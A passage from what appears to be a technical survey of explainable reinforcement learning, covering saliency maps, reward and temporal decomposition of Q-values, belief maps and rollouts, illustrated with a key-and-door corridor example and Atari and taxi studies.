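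Some networks contain an attention module, which gives each region of the image a weight and lets more information through from regions with high weights. These weights can serve as a saliency map. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added such a module to an Atari agent in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, and the agent performed about as well as it had without the module. A weight shows how much information the network lets through from a region, which may differ from how much the region affects the action. Developers also have to train the module together with the agent, so this method cannot explain an agent that was already trained without one.

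A more recent method, VisionMask, trains a second network to draw the maps while the agent stays unchanged. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, describe how it produces a mask m_i for every action i, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask turns the state s into a new image,

s_i = s · m_i + r · (1 − m_i)

in which pixels with a value near 1 stay visible and pixels with a value near 0 give way to the background r. Training favours masks that lead the agent to its chosen action when it sees only the visible part. It also favours masks whose hidden part, shown alone, leaves the agent with no preference among the actions, and it penalises masks that cover a large area. A value near 1 therefore marks a pixel as part of a small set that is enough to produce the action. Blurring, by contrast, tests each area separately and can miss the effect of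 several areas together.

### What a highlighted key and door would show

Suppose the agents in the corridor receive an image of it, with the key, the door and the exit as separate objects. Suppose also that their Q-values remain exactly right when an object is missing. The second assumption is generous, because real networks may respond unpredictably to altered images.

On square 3, agent A goes left, which has a Q-value of 0.531. A needs the key to open the door, so hiding either object reduces the Q-value to 0. Object saliency therefore gives both objects the same score, 0.531. The table compares A with three other agents that also go left from square 3. Agent C earns its reward for picking up the key. Agent D, which is new, earns a reward of 1 once it has stepped on both the key's square and the door's square, in either order.

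| Agent | What earns the reward | Score of key | Score of door | Score of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaching the door with the key | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| B | Reaching the exit | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | Picking up the key | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Visiting both squares | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |

If the key is bright on the saliency map, we can rule out agent B. If the door is bright, we can rule out agent C, so we can use attribution to tell A from C when the door is a separate object in the image.

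But the map does not distinguish A from D. For A, the key is a means of opening the door, whereas for D it only marks a place to visit, and the door could stay locked. SARFA does not help, because it gives both objects a score of 0.049 for A and 0.026 for D. Viewers normally see only relative brightness, so the key and the door look equally bright in both maps.

The map also leaves out the order of the visits. An agent rewarded for visiting the door first and the key second would have a map with an equally bright key and door. It would go right from square 3, so an observer could work out the order from that move, but the map would add nothing. If the key and the door were on the same side of the agent, even the first move could be the same for both orders. Someone who reads A's map as "fetch the key, then open the door" is supplying the order and the purpose from their own knowledge of keys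 and doors.

The same argument applies beyond the corridor. A blurring or object-masking map depends only on the network's outputs for the current image and for altered copies of it, so any two agents that give the same outputs for those images have the same map, whatever they would do in other states. A plan relates actions at different times, and one map is compatible with many different sequences of later actions. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the agent's plan, its current goal and outside events among the causes of behaviour that such maps ignore.

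Giving each object a single score also hides how objects work together. Suppose there were two keys on square 1. Hiding either one would leave A's Q-value unchanged, so both would score 0, even though A needs a key to open the door. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied such cases with networks trained on simple logical rules, like "both inputs" or "either input". None of the saliency methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario, and many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero.

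They found that scores for pairs of inputs helped distinguish the logical relations. In the corridor, a pair score would show that hiding both the key and the door hurts A no more than hiding one of them, which suggests that each is useless without the other. But the same is true for D, so the pair score would not show what the key is for.

### Forty-six claims and three further tests

In practice, researchers drew much bolder conclusions from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and collected from 11 of them 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated a bright area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with additional experimental evidence. For one, researchers drew more maps from further runs of the game. For the other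 two, they changed the image, for example by adding an object, and checked how the agent responded.

Some of the claims were impossible to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a standard form for such claims, which states what concept is salient, what representation the agent has learned as a result, and what behaviour this leads to. Researchers can then change the concept and see whether the rest of the claim holds.

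They also objected to the way the maps change the image. A blurred patch or a grey square never occurs in the game, so the network's response to it may mean little. They ran their own tests in Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can edit the game's state and get a normal image of the result. They tested three claims with Jacobian, blurring and object maps.

Atrey and colleagues' first example came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often make a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce between the ceiling and the top bricks and score quickly. One saliency map showed a bright tunnel, which seemed to support the common belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be bright too. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and found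 that the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well, or reflecting the whole arrangement, did not restore the original pattern. Neither the presence of a tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain the brightness.

This result refutes the idea that the agent responds to tunnels wherever they are, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them. The test also measured how bright the tunnel was on the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball.

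The second claim concerns a course of action more directly. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the agent has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own figure. Amidar is predictable, so an agent could use the score to tell where it is on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

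The agent earned less reward in all four versions, usually because it died early, but the size of the loss varied. The score's brightness on the saliency map hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score reduced the agent's reward. But it did not show how the agent used the score, and the maps looked similar even when the agent behaved very differently.

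The third claim was that nearby enemies are brighter because the agent has learned to watch for them. This had seemed plausible to the researchers when they watched the maps, but in 1,000 recorded frames the relationship between distance and brightness was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, brightness barely changed for any of the five.

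Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploration and cannot support an explanation by themselves. Their experiments covered only two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong. The survey gives a more general reason for caution, because it found that researchers rarely checked these claims.

### Benchmarks without a right answer

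A saliency map can also fail at the simpler task of showing which parts of the image affect the output. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game.

Huber and colleagues began with a sanity check already used on image classifiers. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer, and drew a new map after each replacement. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. Maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer became random, even though this layer has the most direct effect on the action. This was probably because the method's formula adds up changes across all actions. When Huber and colleagues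 measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

In the second test, they hid the whole image and then revealed it a little at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the network's original output should return quickly. They measured this with the area under the curve of output against pixels revealed. They hid pixels with either black or random colours and measured two outputs: the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the state is, and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value.

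No method did well on all combinations. With black pixels, SARFA was best at identifying what affected the advantage in three of the four games. In Pac-Man, for example, it scored 1.70, compared with 0.06 for maps of random numbers. But with random colours, the random maps scored higher than all five methods in two games, Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins were tiny compared with the variation between states, so the methods were essentially no better than chance in those two games.

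Part of the reason was that the methods and the tests altered the image in different ways. When Huber and colleagues changed SARFA to use blurring, its score in Frostbite rose from 0.20 to 0.73 when the test used random colours, but its results with black pixels fell to about the level of random maps. A good score may therefore show only that a map predicts how the network responds to one kind of change to the image.

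The difference between the two outputs also matters for anyone interested in plans. Most of the methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good sign of how well the game is going, but SARFA did not highlight it in any map the researchers looked at. A map of the state's value and a map of the action choice explain different things, even if they come from the same network and look alike.

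In tests by Zuo and colleagues, an agent for Super Mario Bros chose its original action 95.9 per cent of the time when it saw only the part of the image that VisionMask had selected, compared with 16.9 per cent for either the blurring method or SARFA. This comparison favours VisionMask, which trains on almost exactly this task, while the other two were never meant to produce an image the agent could act on. In a driving simulation, VisionMask did only slightly better than SARFA, with 98.1 per cent against 97.6 per cent. Zuo and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the maps with information about the agent's long-term goals and future rewards.

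The results also show that some measures are easy to satisfy. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, gave the most stable maps when the image changed slightly. But its maps spread importance almost evenly over the whole image, so little in them could change.

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Puri and colleagues tried to establish one by asking three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than earlier methods did. Huber and colleagues point out that this measures agreement with human reasoning. A map could score well and still be unfaithful to an agent that found the move in another way.

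*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical images, reports that test results still depend on what replaces the hidden pixels, how large the hidden areas are and which output the researchers measure.

### Finding the wrong cues

Researchers do know what a map should show when they have planted the cue themselves. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the image in three Atari games. The hints encoded an expert agent's move for one group of agents and were random for the other. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games, because the hint pixels were bright only for agents that relied on them. A later section covers user studies of whether other people can use such maps to spot the fault.

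Researchers have also used maps to find faults that nobody planted. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an agent that scored better than humans at a pinball game. As training went on, the flippers disappeared from the agent's relevance maps, so the researchers looked more closely at how it played. The agent moved the ball near a high-scoring switch, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges. The maps suggested that the flippers didn't matter, but the researchers found the sequence of moves by watching the game.

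Greydanus and colleagues had a similar experience with a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The maps suggested that it was not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers examined the reward. They found that the agent received a reward of zero, and therefore no direct penalty, when a ghost caught it.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to answer Atrey and colleagues. In it, Beylier, Selder and colleagues add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over a fixed set of images and track these averages throughout training. Because the images stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network. The researchers then test what the averages suggest by changing the game and measuring the agent's behaviour.

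In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the relevance for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO. This suggested that changing the colour of the bricks would harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents more, and it did. They lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

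In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the saliency maps assigned that ball some relevance, and the agents still used some of their moves to hit it. Three other saliency methods showed the same main patterns in both games.

These results show that a map can produce a prediction that holds up in an experiment. But the predictions are about which objects an agent relies on, not what it will do with them. A developer who knows that a DQN agent depends on the colour of the bricks can better predict when it will fail, but cannot tell from this which bricks it is trying to reach.

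### Maps in sequence

An obvious response to the argument about single moments is to draw a map for every frame and play the maps as a video, as Greydanus and colleagues did for whole episodes. In Space Invaders, an alien became bright in the map for the choice of action, then in the map for the state's value, shortly before the agent shot it. In Breakout, the far left of the wall suddenly became bright in the value map and stayed bright for about 70 frames while the agent made a tunnel there. The researchers had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game, and they described the change as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

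Such a video gives better evidence about timing than any single map. It can show that the agent starts to depend on a region before acting on it. In Breakout, the bright area persists, as one might expect if the agent had a lasting target, but an agent without a plan could produce the same pattern if each new gap in the bricks made the next shot at the same place more valuable. The value map does not show which event the network associates with the region or, because the formula squares the change, whether the region raises or lowers the expected reward.

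The corridor shows that even a complete sequence of maps can be ambiguous. Agents A and D both have a bright key and a bright door on squares 3 and 2. Once they step onto the key, it disappears and only the door is bright until they reach it. Their Q-values are the same at every step, so their object-saliency maps are too. Someone who watched both videos from beginning to end would not learn that only one of the agents needs the key to open the door.

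Starting the agents on square 4 would tell them apart. A would still go left to fetch the key, while D would go right because visiting the door first would now be quicker. The original video does not include this situation, so Atrey and colleagues' advice to follow a map with an experiment applies to sequences too.

Saliency maps can also miss information that an agent holds in memory. The Sokoban networks in the previous section kept their routes in activations that carry over from one step to the next. The blurring formula changes only the latest image, not what the network stored earlier. An object essential to a plan could therefore look dark on the map because the network had already recorded its position. This may have happened in Pong. As the agent prepared a winning shot, its own paddle was bright but the approaching ball was not. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the ball's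 movement was so predictable that the agent hardly needed to check it, and that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against one particular opponent. Confirming their explanation would require testing the agent against a less predictable opponent.

They also tried to measure memory's importance directly, by shrinking the network's stored values by 1 per cent at each moment. This had the greatest effect just before the ball hit the paddle. They called the result preliminary, since the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that point. Even a reliable version of this test would show when the memory mattered but not what it contained.

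The saliency maps for agents A and D leave out what should happen at the door. A's reward depends on the door opening, while D's depends only on reaching it. Some methods add this information to the map by calculating saliency for one future reward. Others set the image aside and report the outcomes the agent expects.

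## Explaining an action by the outcomes the agent expects

An expected outcome is a future state, event or reward predicted to follow an action under the agent's policy. An agent "expects" an outcome only in the sense that a network or table has learned to predict it. Of the works on expected outcomes that Saulières surveys, 16 report future states and 10 report future rewards. Many of the reward methods split the Q-value into parts.

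### What a Q-value adds together

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can go up or down. If it goes up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points. If it goes down, it collects four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The two numbers look similar, but the discounted rewards behind them are very different:

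| Path | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Without discounting, both paths are worth 4 points. The last coin arrives at the same step as the chest, so the drone prefers to go down only because the other three coins arrive earlier. An operator could also see from the table that if the flight ends early, the drone could get nothing by going up, but would probably have collected some coins by going down.

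An experimenter can recover some of the hidden information by changing the state and seeing how the value changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with an agent for Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. One is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers added and removed the diamond and the pickaxe while keeping everything else the same. In 95.61 per cent of the states they tested, the value was highest when both were present. The value therefore usually reflected whether the agent could collect the diamond, not just whether one was in view.

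The same agent ended 69 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava. Each loss of health reduced its reward by 0.1, whereas lava ended the episode without a penalty. Just before the agent entered the lava, the predicted value was negative in 71.84 per cent of cases, and food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2 per cent. This fits the explanation that the agent was avoiding health losses it expected soon, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying. But a negative value doesn't show which losses it includes or when they are due. Also, the value came from the critic, a network that helps train the policy but doesn't choose actions.

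### Splitting the value by time

Towers and colleagues instead change the network so that it outputs the drone's table directly. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, relies on the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the rewards depend on one another:

E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ] = E[r₀] + E[γ·r₁] + E[γ²·r₂] + …

The left side is the Q-value. The network predicts the first N terms on the right separately and puts everything later into one final term. With N = 3, it outputs four numbers for each action:

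q₀ = E[r₀], q₁ = E[γ·r₁], q₂ = E[γ²·r₂], q₃ = E[γ³·r₃ + γ⁴·r₄ + …]

The four numbers add up to the Q-value, so the agent can still choose the action with the highest total. The total alone isn't enough to recover the four numbers, because many different lists add up to 3.26.

To train the network, the researchers compare its output for the current action with a target built from the next state:

( r, γ·q′₀, γ·q′₁, γ·(q′₂ + q′₃) )

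Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and q′ is the list of predictions for the best action in the next state. Each reward predicted in q′ is one step further from the current state than from the next one, so each prediction moves one place along the list and is multiplied by γ. The last two predictions are combined into one.

Suppose agent A is in the corridor and already has the key. On square 3, its list for moving right is (0, 0, 0.81, 0), because it will open the door on its third move. On square 2, the target is (0, 0, 0, 0.729). The reward is now in the final term, which does not show exactly when the reward will arrive.

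The network has to match each number in the target list. When Towers and colleagues trained it only on the total, it did not learn the correct lists, as one might expect, since many lists have the same total.

They tested the method on Atari agents already trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A new network learned first from stored gameplay and then by playing, while an extra training term kept its policy close to the old one. With 25 separate predictions, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Each score comes from one training run. The new agents trained about 10 per cent more slowly than ordinary DQN agents.

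The new network in Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), can either replace the original agent or explain it. If it replaces the agent, the total of its predictions determines the action, so the list of predictions shows what went into the choice. Used only as an explanation, it is faithful only as far as the two networks agree. Their Q-values became close during retraining but did not match exactly.

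At one moment in Space Invaders, the predictions showed rewards eight or nine steps apart. The predictions for the first two rewards had clear peaks at steps 6 and 15, while the prediction for the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. This spread makes sense because small differences in play add up and make the timing of later shots harder to predict. Because training capped each reward at 1, the researchers could read the predicted values as probabilities.

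Separate outputs also let researchers draw a saliency map for one future reward, whereas a map for an ordinary value estimate combines them all. Towers and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which calculates how strongly the features in one layer of a network affect a chosen output. In their Breakout example, the ball was bright in the map for the next step's reward. In the map for the reward 40 steps ahead, the bricks mattered more than the ball.

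Even a map for one future reward would not distinguish agent A from agent D if it were made by hiding objects. Agent D is rewarded for visiting the key's square and the door's square, so hiding either object removes the same reward for both agents.

### Predicting events as well as rewards

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, let the user choose what to predict. An outcome function o gives a number for every step, such as 1 if the agent picks up the key and 0 if it doesn't. The expected future outcome is

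O_h(s, a) = E[ o at step h ]

when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The first step is step 0. If o marks an event with 1 or 0, O_h is the probability that the event happens at step h. If o is the reward, adding up γ^h·O_h over all steps gives the Q-value.

For the step left from square 3, these predictions are the same for A and D, with both reaching the key on the second move and the door on the seventh. The predictions differ for the step right. A would turn back, pick up the key on its fourth move and reach the door on its ninth. D would continue to the door's square, arriving on its third move, and reach the key on its eighth. An operator could then see that D does not need the key at the door. The next section covers such comparisons between actions.

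Predictions for actions the policy doesn't choose are hard to learn from recordings of the policy at work, because it rarely takes those actions. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore use fixed-horizon learning. They define F_h(s, a) as the discounted total of the outcome over the first h steps, with F₀ = 0, and update it by

F_h(s, a) ← F_h(s, a) + α·( o + γ·F_h₋₁(s′, a′) − F_h(s, a) )

where a′ is the action the policy would choose in the next state s′. An update needs only one recorded step, and any other policy may have chosen the action a. Subtracting two neighbouring totals isolates a single step:

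O_h = ( F_h₊₁ − F_h ) / γ^h

They prove that the estimates in a table converge to the correct values if the data keep covering every action in every state and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof can proceed one horizon at a time because F₁ depends only on observed outcomes, F₂ depends on F₁, and so on.

An explanation has to stop somewhere. If each outcome lies between −1 and 1, the part of the value beyond a horizon of H steps is at most

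γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and 30 steps, this limit is 0.42. With γ = 0.99 and 40 steps, it is 66.9, and it takes 459 steps to bring it below 1. This is the worst case, in which the agent receives the largest possible reward at every later step. But a short horizon can still be misleading when rewards are rare. If the explanation for agent A's first step left covered only six moves, it would show no reward, because the door opens on the seventh.

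Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger and drop them off before its fuel runs out. Each attempt to move uses one unit of fuel and fails 10 per cent of the time because of traffic. They trained the policy and then trained explainers to predict six events. In one position with 10 units of fuel, the explainers predicted a pick-up at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later.

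The predictions also showed that the taxi with 10 units of fuel might run out if it met enough traffic. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer could then adjust the penalty for running out so that the taxi refuels first.

The task was small enough to calculate the true probabilities. The average squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, but the largest individual errors were much more serious:

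| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, which is fair for most states. However, a user who asks about a particular action could still get a badly wrong probability, especially if the policy would not have chosen that action. The errors were mostly underestimates, because every estimate starts at zero and the estimate for each horizon is learned from the estimate for the previous one.

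### Splitting the value by type of reward

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed keeping a separate Q-value for each part. If a racing agent swerves, these values could show whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that others had already split rewards this way to speed up learning.

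If c is a type of reward, the total reward is the sum of the parts r_c, and the total Q-value is the sum of the parts Q_c. Each part learns by

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α·( r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) )

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in the next state. Every part therefore describes the same future, the one in which the agent does what is best overall.

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), estimated the value of each part of the reward as if the agent would next take the action that was best for that part alone. Suppose an agent can go left for 10 points of gold or right for 15 points of treasure, but cannot get both. The agent will go right, so the correct values are 0 for gold and 15 for treasure. HRA would give 10 and 15, a total of 25 that the agent cannot earn.

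Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the consequences in a small grid world, where the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold estimate included gold that it could still fetch but never fetched. An explanation based on these estimates would have been misleading, because they did not describe what the agent would do.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with the correct rule, each part converges to its true value under the optimal policy if the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The standard proof does not apply early in learning, but they show that a similar argument works after a finite number of updates.

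They also used the method to examine agents that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Designers had added shaping rewards, which reward progress such as getting closer to the landing pad. In an agent that landed well, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined its decisions, even near the pad, and the crash penalty had hardly any influence. In the HRA agent, some penalties had large positive values, which is impossible for a reward that can only be negative. A single Q-value would probably have hidden this error, which the researchers traced to the training algorithm. The algorithm produced small positive values early on and then amplified them.

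*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, and uses it to help diagnose problems in learning. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates part of the work by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns each part of the reward separately.

Reward types could immediately distinguish agents A and D if their designers had labelled the rewards "opened the door" and "visited both squares". But the method depends on the designer's labels and can't split a single unlabelled reward. When there are several types, Ruggeri and colleagues show that an explanation can split the value by type and time together, as long as the total reward is a weighted sum of the types.

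### Why a value does not determine a future

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) ask in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* which future states an agent's Q-value is based on. They argue that no method can reliably identify these states after ordinary training, a problem they call value ambiguity.

Their proof uses an agent that makes two choices, each between up and down. If it makes the same choice twice, it earns 2. If it changes direction, it earns 1. There is no discounting or randomness. The argument has four steps:

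1. The explanation must identify the future that the agent expects, meaning the states behind its value estimate.
2. The explainer has only the finished value estimate to work from.
3. At the start, "up, up" and "down, down" are equally good, so the value is 2 whichever the agent expects to follow.
4. A method that infers the future from the value must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

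In this small example, an explainer with the full table of Q-values could still work out what follows each first move. After going up, for instance, the Q-value is 2 for going up again and 1 for going down. Adding a step before the start makes the ambiguity harder to avoid. The Q-value of that extra step is also 2, and the table doesn't show whether the 2 came from the upper route or the lower one.

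Yau and colleagues state the theorem for any task with more than one optimal policy. Such tasks are common. For example, Agent A's two possible first moves are equally good when γ = 1.

### Belief maps

If the finished values don't contain the information, the agent can record it while it learns. Yau and colleagues add a second table, the belief map H. For each action a in each state s, H(s, a) lists all the state-action pairs in the task, with the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each of them. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

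H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α·( 1_s,a + γ·H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) )

Here 1_s,a is a list with a 1 for the current pair and zeros everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with a visit in place of a reward.

After training, agent A's map for the first step left contains 1 for that step, 0.9 for going left from square 2, and 0.81 for going right from square 1 with the key. The numbers keep falling to 0.531 for the final step from square 5 to the door. In this case the map shows the whole route, including the point where the agent has the key.

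The map is consistent with the Q-value if multiplying each expected number of visits by the reward for that pair, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

Σ H(s, a)[x] · R(x) = Q(s, a)

The sum covers all state-action pairs x, and R(x) is the reward for x. In the corridor only the final step earns a reward, so the sum is 0.531 × 1, which is correct. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the equation holds throughout training:

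1. At the start, every entry in both tables is zero, so both sides are zero.
2. Suppose the equation holds before an update. Multiply each list in the update rule by the rewards and add up the results. The old map gives Q(s, a), the list 1_s,a gives the reward r, and the next state's map gives Q(s′, a*).
3. The left side therefore becomes Q(s, a) + α·( r + γ·Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ). This is exactly the new Q-value, so the equation still holds.

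The proof requires each state-action pair to have a fixed reward. In blackjack the result of a hand depends on cards the player hasn't seen, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a map is correct. In the corridor, a map with 0.531 for the final step and arbitrary values everywhere else would pass the test, because all the other rewards are zero. Tables avoid this problem because the same experience and the same rule fill in every entry. With neural networks, a separate network learns the map from random starting weights, so the first step of the proof fails. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the map could then attribute the wrong intention to the agent. Checking the equation would not reveal errors about states that earn no reward.

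### What the agent learned to expect and what will happen

Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method can produce explanations like theirs. This is true if the explainer has only the values, or if the question is which experiences produced them. But many users want to know what will happen if the agent takes this action now, and we can answer that after training by running the policy.

The simplest way to find the expected outcomes is a rollout. The user sets a simulator to the current state, takes the action in question and lets the policy choose every action after that. If the environment is random, the user repeats this many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. Rollouts also work when Q-values are tied, because the policy still has to choose an action. If it chooses at random, repeated rollouts show both routes in proportion to how often the policy takes them.

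The taxi explainers also learn about a finished policy, but they don't contradict the theorem because they use recorded steps from the environment, which the theorem's explainer doesn't have. Another option is to build the forecast into the policy. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) trains a policy to output its current action and a prediction of its next few. The paper calls the result a short-term plan, but an agent can predict its actions accurately without using the predictions to choose them.

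Yau and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two questions with a blackjack example in which the dealer shows a 5 and the player, who has 7, takes another card. They show a belief map beside a simulation of the policy, both for a well-trained agent and for a weaker one that learned from a small, fixed replay buffer (a store of past experience). The weaker agent's belief map gave too high a chance of going bust after taking a card, so the agent stopped taking cards too early.

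Rollouts would show a developer that the agent stops too early, while the belief map suggests that the cause lies in the experience the agent learned from. Rollouts are also more useful to a player who wants to know the real risk of taking a card. The belief map explains the agent's choice more faithfully, but it gives a poor forecast because the agent's expectation is mistaken.

The belief map can also differ from the simulated outcomes when the agent has plenty of experience. In a pole-balancing task, repeated simulations from the same starting point gave identical results, but the belief map was spread over many states. The agent observed positions and speeds only in coarse categories, so it could not distinguish between some starting points that led to different futures.

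The distinction applies to the other methods. When a network with temporal reward decomposition chooses the actions, its predictions show what it learned to expect. Ruggeri and colleagues' explainers instead estimate what will happen under the policy, and would not reveal that the policy had learned from misleading data.

### Branching futures and distant rewards

An average can hide differences between possible futures. If an agent expects a reward of 0.5 at step 23 and 0.5 at step 24, it may be certain of one reward but unsure when it will come, or it may have an even chance of a reward at each step and could get both or neither. The taxi explanations have the same problem. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi might still refuel if it met traffic early on, but separate probabilities for refuelling and drop-off don't show which events belong to the same future.

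Belief maps also overlay possible futures, and when γ = 1 they don't show the order of events. In the taxi task that Yau and colleagues used, the outward and return journeys appeared on the same map, which became clearer only as the taxi got closer to its destination.

A single rollout shows which events happen together and in what order, but only for one possible future. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise a 2018 method by van der Waa and colleagues for showing only the most likely trajectory. In Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi task, a route of eight moves has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of meeting no traffic, so the most likely trajectory, which meets none, would happen less than half the time. Running many rollouts shows more of the possible futures but can still miss rare events. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance in each rollout, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 rollouts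 will include one.

Ruggeri and colleagues suggest predicting the full range of outcomes instead of the average, and Towers proposes doing this for each future reward. This would show how uncertain each step is, but not necessarily how outcomes at different steps depend on one another.

Rollouts also need a simulator or a learned model of the environment. With a learned model, each simulated state becomes the starting point for the next prediction, so small errors accumulate. If each step had a 98 per cent chance of being right, 45 per cent of 40-step rollouts would be right throughout. Fixed-horizon learning doesn't feed predicted states back into a model, but it trains the estimate for each horizon on the estimate for the previous one, so errors can still pass between them. This caused the underestimates in the taxi task.

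Distant rewards are difficult for any method with a fixed number of outputs. Temporal reward decomposition can cover more time by grouping steps. For example, six outputs can each cover five steps, spanning the same range as 30 separate outputs but with less precise timing. In the Atari tests, neither the number of outputs nor the size of the groups had much effect on the final scores. But Towers notes that the method works best when rewards are frequent. If the only reward is hundreds of steps away, most of the predictions are zero, and small errors can look like expected rewards. Adding more outputs would make this noise harder to interpret.

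A more basic problem is that a full belief map grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. The corridor has 14 states and two actions, which makes 28 pairs. Each pair needs a list of 28 numbers, so the full map has 784. The taxi task in Yau and colleagues' study has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 pairs, so a full map would need 9 million numbers. An agent that sees images has far too many possible states to list.

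Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a small set of concepts instead of every state. In chess, one such concept could be a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. A move could then be explained as likely to lead to a pinned knight later in the game, as long as someone had included pins among the concepts.

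## Why this course of action and not another

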